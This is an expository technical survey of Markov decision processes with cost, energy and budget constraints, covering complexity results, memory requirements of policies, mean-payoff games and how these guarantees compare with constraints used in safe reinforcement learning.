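In many planning problems, the total cost never decreases and the process eventually ends. Haase and Kiefer (2014), in *The Odds of Staying on Budget*, study MDPs with non-negative integer costs in which every policy almost surely reaches a target state. They ask whether some policy has at least a given probability of arriving with an acceptable total cost. Because the total never decreases, arriving with a cost of at most B is the same as staying within [0,B] throughout. They also allow more complicated conditions on the final cost,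 such as being either at most 10 or exactly 25.

One of their examples shows why a policy should take the money already spent into account. The first stage costs 1 or 3, with equal probability. In the second stage, the policy can choose an action that always costs 3 or one that costs 1 or 6, with equal probability. The budget is 5. Always choosing the fixed cost succeeds with probability 1/2, as does always choosing the uncertain cost. The best policy chooses the fixed cost if the first stage cost 1, for a total of 4, and the uncertain cost if the first stage cost 3. It succeeds with probability 3/4. Minimising the expected cost would lead to the fixed cost in both cases, because 3 is less than the uncertain action's average of 3.5.

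Pairing states with costs up to the largest number in the condition again gives an exponential-time algorithm. Haase and Kiefer investigate when a faster one is possible:

| Model | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Markov chain without cycles | PP-complete |
| Any Markov chain | in PSPACE and PosSLP-hard |
| MDP without cycles | PSPACE-complete |
| Any MDP | EXPTIME-complete |

PP, which contains NP, is the class of problems for which a randomised polynomial-time algorithm answers "yes" with probability at least 1/2 exactly when "yes" is correct. Markov chains without cycles fit this definition because the algorithm can simulate one run and check its cost. PosSLP asks whether a sequence of additions, subtractions and multiplications, starting from 0 and 1, produces a positive number. This is difficult because a short sequence can produce a number with exponentially many digits. So comparing a probability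 with a threshold can be hard even when there is no policy to choose. Checking that a Markov chain almost surely stays within given limits, however, takes polynomial time.

The hardness of the MDP problems is easiest to see when the final cost must equal a target T exactly. Suppose the numbers 2, 5 and 5 come up in turn and T = 7. The policy decides whether to include the first and last numbers, and a fair coin flip determines whether the middle one is included. The policy can succeed with probability 1 by including the 2 and then including the last 5 only if the middle 5 was left out. If the last number is 4 instead, the best possible probability of success is 1/2.

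To succeed with probability one, the policy must succeed for every sequence of coin tosses, so the task is again as hard as if an opponent chose the tosses. With longer lists, deciding whether such a policy exists is PSPACE-hard, even though the process has no cycles. Haase and Kiefer use countdown games to show that the general problem, which allows cycles, is EXPTIME-hard.

If the only condition is that the cost must not exceed B, a policy normally gains nothing by reaching an exact total. Haase and Kiefer change this by giving each step a small chance of ending the process early, proportional to the step's cost. Ending early with a cost of at most B counts as success, but reaching the last stage leads to a cost above B. The best policy therefore accumulates as much cost as possible before the last stage without exceeding B, and the chance of success is highest if that total can be exactly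 B. This proves that the problem is PSPACE-hard for a single upper limit, even without cycles. For MDPs with cycles, they left open whether a single upper limit also makes the problem EXPTIME-hard.

A related problem is to find the smallest budget that is sufficient with a given probability τ below one. Haase and Kiefer show that under every policy, the cost stays within the following budget with probability at least τ:

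B = k · ⌈n · (−ln(1 − τ)/p^n + 1)⌉

Here, k is the largest cost of a single step, n is the number of states, p is the smallest positive transition probability, and the brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. An algorithm can then look for the smallest sufficient budget by repeatedly halving the range between 0 and B, solving the original problem each time.

The formula can greatly overestimate the budget needed. For the robot that searches for its dock at a cost of 1 per attempt, with n = 2, p = 1/2 and τ = 0.95, it gives a budget of 26, but 5 is enough, because the robot finds the dock within five attempts with probability 31/32, or about 97%.

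## What changes when only one limit matters?

Many applications need only one of the two limits. A robot must not run out of charge, but a full battery does it no harm, and a project may spend less than its fixed budget. The energy objective from the first section requires that the running total never fall below a floor. Reversing all the signs turns this into the requirement that a total cost never exceed a ceiling, so the same methods work for both.

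With a single limit, one number per state describes the winning region. This number, B(s), is the smallest budget with which some policy starting in s is certain never to overspend. If no finite budget is enough, B(s) is infinite.

### The least budget for each state

Costs are easiest to work with here. An action's cost is its weight with the sign reversed, so a negative cost adds to the budget.

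Suppose that the policy has a budget of b in state s and takes an action with cost c. It then has b − c left, and this must be enough for the next state t. Since the guarantee has to hold on every possible run, it must be enough for every t to which the action can lead, however unlikely. The action is therefore safe exactly when b is at least c plus the largest B(t) among the possible next states. The policy can pick the action that needs the least, and the budget must never be negative, so

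B(s) = max(0, min over actions of [cost + max over possible next states t of B(t)]).

This equation can have several solutions, and we want the smallest. For example, if the only action in s leaves the budget unchanged and leads back to s, the equation reduces to B(s) = max(0, B(s)), which every non-negative number satisfies, although the budget needed is 0. In any finite solution, a policy that starts in s with budget B(s) and always takes a minimising action has at least B(t) left whenever it reaches a state t. The budgets in the solution are therefore sufficient, so they can't be smaller than the least sufficient budgets. The least sufficient budgets also solve the equation, so they are its smallest solution.

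To find them, we can set all budgets to 0 and apply the right-hand side of the equation again and again. After k rounds, the number for s is the budget needed to get through k steps. Here is an example with three states:

| State | Action | Cost | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | sure | 4 | t |
| s | risky | 1 | t or u, with probability 1/2 each |
| t | earn | −5 | s |
| u | retry | 1 | s or u, with probability 1/2 each |

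The first six rounds give the following budgets:

| Round | s | t | u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| 6 | 4 | 0 | 6 |

In round 3, for example, the sure action needs 4 + 0 = 4 units in s. The risky action needs 1 + 2 = 3, where the 2 is included because the action might lead to u. The risky action therefore needs a smaller budget for up to three steps. From round 5 on, the sure action needs less, so the budget for s stays at 4. The budget for u rises by 1 each round because the retries can fail any number of times in a row.

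An algorithm needs a rule for recognising when a number will grow forever. If a memoryless policy succeeds with a finite budget, it cannot reach any cycle with a positive total cost, since enough trips round such a cycle would use up the budget. Deleting cycles from one of its paths therefore never lowers the path's cost, and a path that repeats no state has at most n − 1 steps in an MDP with n states. If no action costs more than M, a finite B(s) is at most (n − 1)·M. In the example, this bound is 2 · 4 = 8. The number for u reaches 9 in round 9, so B(u) is infinite.

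The minimising action in a state does not depend on how much of the budget is left, so the policy can be memoryless. In the example, it always takes the sure action in s. With two limits, a policy may need exponential memory.

### From energy to mean payoff

The equation for B(s) depends on which next states are possible but not on their probabilities. It would be the same if an opponent picked the next state, which is consistent with the equivalence between almost-sure energy objectives and two-player energy games.

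Energy games are in turn equivalent to mean-payoff games. In a mean-payoff game, two players move a token along the weighted edges of a finite graph, and whoever controls the current position chooses the next edge. One player tries to maximize the long-run average weight, and the other tries to minimize it. The value of a position is the average that results when both play optimally from there. *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them* (Dorfman and Zwick, 2026) restates a classical theorem that both players have memoryless strategies that are optimal from every position.

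This theorem makes the link to energy short. Let the controller be the player who wants a high average.

- *The value is at least 0.* Fix an optimal memoryless strategy for the controller. The opponent cannot reach any cycle of negative weight, because going round it forever would bring the average below 0. The total can then fall only by a limited amount, so some finite budget is enough.
- *The value is negative.* Fix an optimal memoryless strategy for the opponent. Every cycle that the controller can still reach has negative weight, so the total falls without limit and no budget is enough.

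A finite budget therefore exists exactly when the value of the game is at least 0. This value can differ from the maximal mean payoff of the MDP. From u, the policy almost surely reaches s and can then alternate between the sure action and earning. This gains 1 unit every two steps, so the maximal mean payoff is 1/2. In the game, the opponent can make every retry fail, so the value of u is −1.

A method for solving mean-payoff games can also find the budgets themselves. To test whether a budget of b is enough in s, we let the opponent move the token back to s at any time, which gives the controller a gain of b. If the controller can keep its net loss within b, each return to s completes a round trip of total weight at least 0. If it cannot, the opponent can wait until the loss exceeds b and then return to s, making the total negative. So b is enough exactly when the value of s in the new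 game is at least 0. We can then find B(s) by binary search between 0 and (n − 1)·M, which takes about as many tests as (n − 1)·M has binary digits.

The exact budgets are useful because they immediately yield a policy, which is to take a minimising action in every state. Optimal strategies for the mean-payoff game cannot be read off its values in this way. Dorfman and Zwick prove that finding them from the values is as hard, up to polynomial factors, as solving the game from scratch, even if all the values are 0.

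### How hard is it to compute the budgets?

Memoryless strategies give short proofs for both answers. If a finite budget is enough, the controller's strategy proves it, because the Bellman–Ford algorithm can check in polynomial time that no reachable cycle has negative weight. If no finite budget is enough, the opponent's strategy proves it in a similar way. The problem is therefore in both NP and coNP, as Chatterjee and Doyen point out. Most complexity theorists doubt that any NP-complete problem is in coNP, so membership in both classes was long a reason to hope for a polynomial-time algorithm.

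Zwick and Paterson, in *The complexity of mean payoff games on graphs*, gave a pseudo-polynomial algorithm for mean-payoff games in 1996. The iteration for B(s) is pseudo-polynomial too. Each round before the last raises at least one of the n budgets by at least 1, and any budget that rises above (n − 1)·M is infinite, so the number of rounds is at most about n²M. This is fast if the costs are small. But if the sure action in the example cost 1,000,000 instead of 4, and earning brought in 1,000,001, the budget for s would still rise by only 1 per round and would take a million rounds to settle.

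Later algorithms used random choices to run faster for large weights, but they still needed more than polynomial time. In March 2026, Ohlmann wrote in *A symmetric recursive algorithm for mean-payoff games* (2026) that, despite decades of work, nobody knew a deterministic algorithm that took less than exponential time. That autumn, *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of results that an unreleased OpenAI model produced, listed quasipolynomial algorithms for mean-payoff games and several related games. The exponent in the running time of such an algorithm grows only like a power of the logarithm of the input's length. Dorfman and Zwick added a note, dated September 25, to their own paper about the result for mean-payoff games.

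A polynomial-time algorithm followed in November. In *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games*, Lu, Xiao and Fang (2026) prove that a game in which chance picks the next edge at k of the positions can be solved in N^(O(2^k)) arithmetic operations, where N is the number of positions and edges plus 2. This is polynomial in N for any fixed k. In the game for an energy objective, the opponent makes all the choices that chance makes in the MDP, so k = 0 no matter how many random outcomes the MDP has. The algorithm can therefore compute in polynomial time whether a finite budget exists and how large it has to be.

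The algorithm first solves a discounted version of the game, in which the weight of step h counts only β^h times, for some β slightly below 1. It keeps one strategy for each player:

1. For every position, it computes what the controller's current strategy guarantees against the best reply, and what the opponent's current strategy concedes against the best reply. The true value lies between these two numbers.
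2. It changes some of the moves in both strategies so that the largest gap between the two numbers shrinks by at least half.
3. It repeats this until the gap is 0, when both strategies are optimal.

Repeatedly halving a gap could take very long if the gap could be arbitrarily small. Lu and colleagues show that the possible positive gaps lie within a polynomial number of ranges, and that a polynomial number of halvings is enough to cross each range. They also compute a β so close to 1 that optimal strategies for the discounted game are also optimal for the long-run average.

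The number of operations depends on the size of the graph but not on the size of the weights, so the algorithm is strongly polynomial. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that earlier polynomial-time methods for linear programming were not, because they could need more operations when the input numbers had more digits. OpenAI published a strongly polynomial method for linear programming on November 24, 2026, and Lu and colleagues adapt one of its constructions for step 2.

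Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, also lists a polynomial-time algorithm for games with any number of random positions, while Lu and colleagues cite only a quasipolynomial one for this general case. Energy objectives do not need the extension. For models with small costs, the simple iteration will probably remain more practical, because each round of the new algorithm requires much more calculation.

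The result also settles a question that Chatterjee and Doyen left open in 2011. They knew that a polynomial-time algorithm for energy objectives would give one for parity games, which computer scientists use to check logical specifications. No polynomial-time algorithm for parity games was known at the time.

### Penalties that are never negative

In safe reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy by trial and error while keeping some measure of harm within limits. The penalties are usually zero or positive. For example, each collision might add a penalty of 1 and everything else 0. The total penalty can then never fall, which makes the problem much simpler.

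Once the total penalty exceeds its ceiling, it can never drop back, so requiring the total to stay within the ceiling from some point on is as strict as requiring it at every step. Since the penalties are integers, a run that stays within a ceiling of D has at most D steps with a positive penalty. Every such run therefore eventually stops incurring penalties, and it almost surely settles in an end component in which all penalties are 0.

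Such an end component may exist and still be too risky to reach, like the unpowered dock for the robot that has to search for it. To find the states where a finite budget is enough, and to compute these budgets, we can work upwards from 0:

1. Delete every action with a positive penalty. Then keep deleting states that have no action left and actions that might lead to a deleted state. In the states that survive, a policy can avoid all penalties forever, so their budget is 0.
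2. In the original MDP, look at the remaining states and their actions with a positive penalty. If all the possible next states of an action already have a budget, add the largest of these budgets to the penalty. Let d be the smallest sum.
3. Give the budget d to every remaining state from which a policy can move free of charge until it takes an action that d covers or reaches a state that already has a budget. The policy may also keep moving free of charge forever. Another round of deletions finds these states.
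4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until step 2 finds no suitable action. The states that still have no budget need an infinite one.

Each repetition assigns a budget to at least one state, so there are at most n repetitions. Without random outcomes, the method amounts to Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds the shortest routes on a map by fixing the distances to the nearest places first. When outcomes are random, B(s) is the length of a worst-case shortest path, where the policy chooses the actions and each action is assumed to have the outcome that makes the path longest.

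Suppose a courier has to get home, where staying costs nothing. The main road costs 5 and always leads home. A track costs 1 and leads home with probability 0.9, but otherwise ends at a flooded ford, from which a detour home costs 3. The track can therefore cost up to 1 + 3 = 4, which is less than the main road, so the courier needs a budget of 4 at the start.

Suppose that the detour fails half the time and leaves the courier at the ford, where it can only spend another 3 units and try again. No finite budget is then guaranteed to be enough from the ford, so the courier has to take the main road with a budget of 5. The track would be the better choice under a limit on the expected cost, because it costs only 1 + 0.1 · 6 = 1.6 units on average, even though its actual cost can exceed any budget.

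This method works because the budget for a state depends only on states whose budgets are no larger. The algorithm can therefore settle the budgets in increasing order without revising any. With gains, this order no longer works because a smaller budget can depend on a larger one. In the earlier example, the budget for t is 0 because the policy's earnings cover the 4 units it needs in s.

Deciding whether a policy can keep a total between two given limits is EXPTIME-complete in general, but it takes only polynomial time if the total never decreases. The polynomial-time result depends on requiring certainty, because Haase and Kiefer's hardness result for a single upper limit applies to probabilities below one. To be certain of staying within the limit, the policy only has to prepare for the worst outcome of each action, whatever the total so far.

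A program that learns B(s) from experience therefore only has to discover which outcomes are possible and what they cost.

### What an upper limit would forbid

Without an upper limit, a policy can stay in a pumping end component, where the total tends to plus infinity. How much this helps depends on whether the same lower limit must apply to all runs.

If each run may have its own floor, pumping is enough, because a total that tends to plus infinity has a lowest point. In an example from Mayr and colleagues, the energy level drifts upwards at random, and a starting credit of k lasts forever with probability 1 − 1/2^k. No starting credit is therefore certain to last, even though almost every run has a floor. Inside an end component, a policy can give almost every run a floor exactly when the maximal mean payoff is positive, or when it is 0 and there is a zero end component. The methods from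 the earlier sections can check this in polynomial time without solving a game.

A shared floor that must hold at every step requires more than a positive mean payoff, as we saw with state u. But such a floor still allows the total to rise forever, which can determine whether a policy succeeds. In the three-state example, a policy that starts in s with 4 units can alternate between the sure action and earning. Its reserve grows by 1 unit in every round and never falls below 0.

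If the reserve also has a maximum capacity, this policy eventually fails, however large that capacity. No other policy does better, for the same reason as with the robot that can charge or clean but cannot wait. If a policy takes the risky action only finitely often, its reserve grows without limit. Otherwise, some series of failed retries almost surely uses up more than the whole capacity.

A real battery usually stops charging when it is full, in which case a capacity of 4 units is enough. The policy leaves s with 4 units, arrives in t with 0, gains 5 and keeps 4 of them. In general, a store that loses its surplus only has to hold the largest finite B(s), because cutting the reserve to this level still leaves enough for every state the policy can reach. A larger store can help only if the policy has a further goal, such as saving up for a trip that uses a lot of energy.

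If a surplus is dangerous, as in a tank that might overflow, the policy needs a safe way to get rid of it. Suppose s has another action that burns 1 unit and leads back to s. A capacity of 5 units is then enough for hard limits. After earning, the policy is in s with 5 units, so it burns 1 and then takes the sure action with the remaining 4. The policy can no longer be memoryless, because its action in s must depend on whether it has 5 units or 4.

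## Can a policy stay within limits and still pursue another goal?

A robot that only has to protect its battery can wait at its dock forever. Most robots also have a task, and a policy may be able to stay within the limits or complete the task, but not both.

A gambler bets one unit at a time on a fair coin and may leave at any point. Without limits, betting until 10 units ahead succeeds with probability 1. If the gambler's total winnings must never fall below −100, the gambler has to leave on reaching −100, and the chance of getting 10 units ahead first is 100/110, or about 91%. No policy does better, because with a floor the average total on leaving cannot exceed 0.

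A second goal can also increase the amount of memory that a policy needs, sometimes without any bound.

### Arriving with enough

Baier and colleagues study a requirement that restricts the total only on arrival: the run must reach a goal state with a total of at least K. They call this weight-bounded reachability. It comes in four versions:

| Question | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Does some policy succeed with positive probability? | polynomial time |
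| Does every policy succeed with probability one? | polynomial time |
| Does some policy succeed with probability one? | in NP and coNP |
| Does every policy succeed with positive probability? | in NP and coNP |

The first version requires only one path to the goal with a weight of at least K, which a shortest-path algorithm can find once the signs of the weights are reversed. If runs end at the goal, the second version requires checking that every policy reaches the goal almost surely and that no path to it weighs less than K.

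The other two versions are at least as hard as mean-payoff games. Baier and colleagues reduce the third to a polynomial number of such games, so it can also be solved in polynomial time with the algorithm that Lu and colleagues published in November 2026. Haase and Kiefer's results imply that the third version would be EXPTIME-hard if the total on arrival had to be exactly K.

A policy may need infinite memory to succeed with probability one. The following example is similar to one by Baier and colleagues. Suppose the docked robot can either charge or set off for its goal, another room. Setting off carries no penalty and succeeds with probability 1/2. Otherwise, the robot gets lost and has to search for its dock again, with a penalty of 1 unit per search.

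The robot starts at the dock with a total of 0. It can charge until its total is K, set off, and charge back up to K whenever it returns from a failed attempt. It almost surely reaches the room, and its total on arrival is exactly K. This works for every K, although the total can fall below any floor on the way.

A policy with finite memory cannot do this. If it has m memory states, it can charge at most m times in a row before setting off, since otherwise it would repeat a memory state and charge forever. But a lost robot may need any number of searches, so it always has some chance of arriving with less than K. This chance can be small. For example, a policy that counts searches only up to 10 and recharges as many units as it counted fails with probability 1/1,025.

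The gambler who wants to leave K units ahead also needs infinite memory, because the policy must track losses of any size. In this example, no policy makes the total tend to plus infinity, but the end component is still weight-divergent, meaning that the total can exceed every upper limit.

If the MDP has no weight-divergent end components, a memoryless policy is enough whenever success is possible. To test a given K, Baier and colleagues turn the MDP into a mean-payoff game by adding a move from the goal back to the start that subtracts K. Any path that reaches the goal with a total weight below K then completes a cycle of negative weight, which the opponent can repeat forever.

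Inside a weight-divergent end component, a policy can first raise the total by any amount, so from there either every K is achievable or none is. To determine which, the algorithm lists all the maximal components of this kind and repeatedly removes some. A component stays on the list if some policy can leave it and almost surely either return to a listed component, with any total, or reach the goal with at most a fixed loss.

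The robot's dock stays on the list because each attempt leads either straight to the goal, at no loss, or back to the dock, where the robot can make up for any loss. If the lost robot could also reach the other room while searching, the dock would fail the test, because the robot might arrive after any number of searches and no initial charge would be enough for every case.

The same method decides whether a policy can almost surely keep the total at or above a given limit L from some point on. The policy must reach either a pumping end component or a state t of a zero end component. In the second case, the total on reaching t must be at least L minus the recurrence value of t, which is enough to cover any later fall.

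### The best average on arrival

Another objective is to minimize the expected cost of reaching the goal, which is known as the stochastic shortest path problem. Only policies that reach the goal almost surely are allowed, and Baier and colleagues call these policies proper. The minimum is finite exactly when no end component is negatively weight-divergent.

The same criterion applies to the highest expected gain if the signs are reversed. The gambler can leave any number of units ahead with probability one, so there is no highest expected gain, even though every bet is fair. If the gambler's total must stay above a floor, however low, the highest expected gain is 0, which the gambler can also achieve by leaving at once.

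Zero end components cause a different problem. Suppose a state has two actions, resting at no cost and leaving for the goal at a cost of 3. The minimal expected cost x satisfies x = min(x, 3), but every number up to 3 solves it. The correct answer is 3, because a proper policy has to leave eventually.

Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis showed in 1991 that the equations have a unique solution if a proper policy exists and every improper policy has an infinite expected cost from at least one state. Resting forever costs 0, so the example violates the second condition. Baier and colleagues show that if the minimum is finite, both conditions hold exactly when there is no zero end component. Their spider construction removes these components without changing the minimum, so the problem can be solved in polynomial time for arbitrary integer weights. De Alfaro had shown this earlier for weights that all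 have the same sign.

### Tasks that recur forever

Many tasks have no final goal state. For example, a server should answer every request, and a robot should keep returning to a room. Computer scientists often express such tasks as parity conditions. Each state has a non-negative integer priority, and a run satisfies the condition if the smallest priority that occurs infinitely often is even.

Two special cases are enough for most of what follows:

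- In a Büchi condition, the priorities are 0 and 1. The run has to visit states of priority 0 infinitely often.
- In a coBüchi condition, the priorities are 1 and 2. The run may visit states of priority 1 only finitely often.

Chatterjee and Doyen study policies that must satisfy a parity condition without ever running out of energy. In their first example, a policy can charge one unit at a time and then try to reach a Büchi state. Each attempt succeeds with probability 1/2, using 20 units if it succeeds and 10 if it fails. The policy can charge 20 units, try, recharge what it used and repeat. It never needs to store more than 20 units, so finite memory is enough.

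This is true of all energy objectives with a Büchi condition. Chatterjee and Doyen prove it with a two-player game. At every random state, the opponent either picks the outcome itself, to try to exhaust the energy, or lets the controller pick, which tests whether a Büchi state is still within reach. The opponent's choice to pick the outcome itself counts as a visit to a Büchi state. If the controller can win, it needs at most 2nW memory states, where n is the number of states in the MDP and W is the largest absolute weight.

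Their 2011 paper claimed the same memory bound for general parity conditions. The proof assumed that a successful policy can eventually commit to one even priority, visit it infinitely often and rule out all smaller priorities for good. Mayr and colleagues refuted this in 2017 with a four-state MDP.

We can think of their example as a machine that works in rounds. In each round, it gains 1 unit of energy with probability 2/3. Otherwise, the policy must either lose 1 unit or use an emergency refill, which adds 1 unit. The energy must never fall below 0, and the machine may use the refill only finitely often.

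The policy can use energy whenever it has any left and refill only when it has none. Because the energy tends to rise, a machine that starts with 0 units has a 1/2 chance of ever needing a refill. After each refill it has 1 unit, and the chance of needing another is 1/4. The chance of at least n more refills is therefore 1/4^n, so the number of refills is almost surely finite. The expected number of refills is 2/3.

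But however much energy it has, the policy might need to refill again. With k units and no further refills, the energy would fall below 0 if the next k + 1 rounds were all losses, which happens with probability 1/3^(k+1).

Finite memory fails because a finite-memory policy produces a finite Markov chain, whose runs settle in bottom strongly connected components (BSCCs). If a reachable BSCC includes the refill, the runs that settle there use it infinitely often. If none does, the runs eventually stop using the refill, and the energy may run out. A successful policy has to track the exact energy level, however high it gets.

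Mayr and colleagues show that if any policy succeeds, a combination of simpler policies does too. If the combined policy can reach a state from which a finite energy store is enough, it can switch to a finite-memory policy at that state. Until then, it follows a policy that satisfies the parity condition and raises the energy on average. When the energy gets too low, it switches to a second policy that safely rebuilds the reserve but may not satisfy the parity condition. With probability 1, it makes this switch only finitely many times. Deciding whether a successful policy exists is in NP and coNP and takes pseudo-polynomial time.

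In another example, a policy can succeed with probability arbitrarily close to one, but not with probability one. The policy can charge for as long as it likes in a state of priority 1, but it must eventually leave to satisfy the parity condition. It then enters the state from the previous section, where the energy drifts upwards at random and no starting credit is certain to last. Charging for longer before leaving always improves the odds of success.

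### When rare exceptions are harmless

The machine needs infinite memory because even very rare refills add up to infinitely many. A policy that tracks its energy only up to b units and ignores any surplus sometimes refills when it does not have to. In the long run, it refills about once every 9 · 2^b − 6 rounds, or once every 9,210 rounds for b = 10.

This breaks a coBüchi condition, but it may be acceptable if refills only cost money. Suppose each round earns 1 unit of money and each refill costs 1,000. With b = 6, the machine refills once every 570 rounds and loses money. With b = 7, it refills once every 1,146 rounds and makes an average profit of about 0.13 per round. The policy therefore needs only a little memory to protect its energy and still make a profit.

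In *Finite-memory Strategies for Almost-sure Energy-MeanPayoff Objectives in MDPs*, Dantam and Mayr (2024) study MDPs with two or more totals, where the first must never run out and each of the others must have a strictly positive mean payoff. They prove that if some policy meets these requirements almost surely, so does a deterministic one with exponentially many memory states. An algorithm can decide in pseudo-polynomial time whether such a policy exists.

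A policy sometimes needs exponential memory, even with five states, two totals and all weights between -1 and 1. Letting the policy make random choices does not reduce the memory needed.

Requiring a mean payoff of at least 0, rather than strictly above 0, can again require infinite memory. Suppose that each refill costs 1 unit of money and nothing earns any. The policy that tracks its energy exactly refills only finitely many times, so its mean payoff is 0. Any successful finite-memory policy keeps refilling at some positive rate, so its mean payoff is negative.

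The same distinction appears when a parity condition is combined with a mean-payoff target but no energy limit. Chatterjee and Doyen show that a policy may need infinite memory to reach a target of at least 0. For example, if each visit to the Büchi state gives a reward of −1 and every other step gives 0, the policy must visit that state infinitely often but at ever longer intervals to average 0. Finite memory is enough for a target above 0. Both versions take polynomial time to decide.

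### Limiting how long a shortfall lasts

A mean-payoff target allows arbitrarily long shortfalls. *Optimising expectation with guarantees for window mean payoff in Markov decision processes* (Gaba and Guha, 2025) gives the example of a power plant that should produce 10 megawatts on average. The plant could meet this target by producing 240 megawatts for one hour a day and nothing for the other 23, which is of little use unless someone can store the energy.

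A window mean-payoff objective requires that, from some point on, every step begin a stretch of at most ℓ steps whose average payoff is at least a given threshold. In the fixed version, ℓ is given in advance, while in the bounded version each run may have its own ℓ.

With a threshold of 0, the total has to return to at least its current level within ℓ steps. Once this condition starts to hold, the total can never fall more than (ℓ − 1) · M below an earlier level, provided no step loses more than M units. This bounds each run's total from below, but not from above. A bounded total also does not guarantee short windows. For example, a total that alternates between 0 and −1 stays within [−1, 0], but if it spends longer at −1 each time, no fixed window length is enough.

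Because the objective ignores any finite beginning, a guarantee that holds on every run is stronger than one that holds with probability one. In *Sure-almost-sure and Sure-limit-sure Window Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes*, Gaba (2026) requires a policy to meet both a lower threshold α on every run and a higher threshold β with probability one.

In one example, a policy can stay where it is, which meets a threshold of 1 on every run, or try to reach a state that meets a threshold of 5. A failed attempt leads back to the start and has a payoff too low for the threshold of 1, but a policy that keeps trying meets the threshold of 5 almost surely.

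No policy can meet the lower threshold on every run and also meet the higher threshold with probability 1. If the policy never stops trying, every attempt could fail, and that run would miss even the lower threshold. If it stops after some number of failures, it misses the higher threshold with positive probability. Allowing more attempts can make this probability arbitrarily small. If each attempt succeeds with probability 1/2, ten attempts reduce it to 1/1,024. If failed attempts still met the lower threshold, the policy could keep trying forever and achieve both.

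Gaba gives the following upper bounds on the number of memory states, up to constant factors in the last two rows. Here, n is the number of states, p is the smallest positive transition probability and M is the largest payoff in absolute value:

| Guarantee | Fixed window length ℓ | Bounded window length |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold on every run | ℓ | 1 |
| One threshold with probability one | ℓ | 1 |
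| α on every run, β with probability one | n · ℓ | n³ · M |
| α on every run, β with probability 1 − ε | n · log(1/ε)/p^n + ℓ | n · log(1/ε)/p^n |

Combining the guarantees requires more memory but does not put the decision problem in a harder complexity class. All four variants take polynomial time when the window length is fixed and written in unary. In the bounded version, all four are in both NP and coNP.

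Gaba and Guha instead maximise the expected window mean payoff subject to a guarantee. If the guarantee must hold on every run, a policy can pursue the higher average for N steps and then switch once to a safe policy. This approach needs at most max(N, ℓ) memory states and can get arbitrarily close to the best possible average, though there may be no policy that attains it.

If a policy only has to stay within the limits with a certain probability, it may have to randomise to meet its other goal. Suppose that staying put has a value of 1, while leaving leads to a value of 9 with probability 0.4 and −1 otherwise. The policy should have a non-negative value with probability at least 0.5 and an expected value of at least 2. Staying has an expected value of only 1. Leaving raises this to 3, but the value is non-negative with probability only 0.4. A policy that stays with probability 1/4 and leaves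 otherwise has a non-negative value with probability 0.55 and an expected value of 2.5.

### What a ceiling does to memory

If the total must stay between a lower limit L and an upper limit U at every step, we can delete the unsafe pairs of a state and a total as described earlier and treat the rest as an ordinary finite MDP. In a finite MDP, a memoryless policy can satisfy a parity condition or a single mean-payoff target almost surely if any policy can. A policy that pursues either goal within the limits therefore needs at most U − L + 1 memory states, the same number that is enough for the limits alone.

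With only a lower limit, the policy may have to track a total that grows forever:

| Goal, in addition to the limits | Lower limit only | Both limits |
|---|---|---|
| Visit certain states infinitely often | finite memory | finite memory |
| Visit certain states only finitely often | possibly infinite | finite memory |
| Mean payoff of another total above 0 | finite memory | finite memory |
| Mean payoff of another total at least 0 | possibly infinite | finite memory |

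A ceiling reduces the memory needed, but it can make the goal impossible. The machine with the emergency refill needs a reserve that can grow without limit. With a store of any fixed size s, it almost surely loses s + 1 rounds in a row infinitely often, so it has to keep refilling forever, even if the store discards any surplus. Mayr and colleagues show that the 2011 argument is correct for stores that discard surplus. If some store size is enough to meet an energy objective with a parity condition, then a policy can meet it with memory at most proportional to the number of states times the largest weight.

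## How do these guarantees compare with the constraints used in safe reinforcement learning?

A reinforcement learning program usually starts without the MDP's probabilities. It tries actions, observes the rewards, and gradually changes its policy to collect more. Safe reinforcement learning also limits costs, such as collisions or energy use. Like these guarantees, many of the limits apply to a total accumulated over a run, but the most common kind restricts only the average of that total over many runs.

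### Limiting the expected cost

The standard model is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), in which each action has both a reward and a cost. The goal is the policy with the highest expected total reward among those whose expected total cost is at most a given limit d. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, describe this limit on expected total cost as the most common type of constraint. They credit Eitan Altman with showing in 1999 that a finite CMDP has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, although it may have to choose actions at random.

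Suppose a policy chooses once between an action with a reward of 1 and a penalty of 20, and an action with no reward or penalty. If the expected penalty must not exceed 10, the best policy picks each action with probability 1/2. Its expected reward is 1/2, whereas a deterministic policy that meets the constraint gets no reward. But half the time, the best policy incurs a penalty of 20, twice the limit.

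Expected costs are convenient because they add up in the same way as expected rewards. If the probabilities are known, a linear program can find an optimal policy, and each limit adds only one constraint to it. Many learning algorithms instead subtract λ times the cost from the reward. They raise λ when the expected cost exceeds the limit and lower it when the expected cost is below the limit. In the example, the right value of λ is 1/20, which makes both actions equally good.

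*Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car that must not use more energy than its battery holds before it reaches a charging station. If the trip takes 40 or 60 units with equal probability, a battery of 50 units satisfies the limit in expectation, but the car runs out of charge on half its trips.

### Seven constraints and one test case

Let c₁, c₂, c₃, … be the step costs, W(n) the total after n steps, and X the final total. To compare the constraints, consider a limit d of 10 and a policy whose only cost comes in the first step. This cost is 100 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise.

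| Constraint | Requirement | Test case | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total | E[X] ≤ d | 1 | passes |
| Expected discounted total | E[c₁ + γc₂ + γ²c₃ + …] ≤ d, with 0 < γ < 1 | 1 | passes |
| Long-run average | the limit of E[W(n)]/n is at most d | 0 | passes |
| Chance constraint at 95% | X ≤ d with probability at least 0.95 | 0.99 | passes |
| Conditional value-at-risk at 95% | the average of X over the worst 5% of runs is at most d | 20 | fails |
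| Almost-sure total | X ≤ d with probability 1 | 0.99 | fails |
| Anytime | W(n) ≤ d at every step n, with probability 1 | 0.99 | fails |

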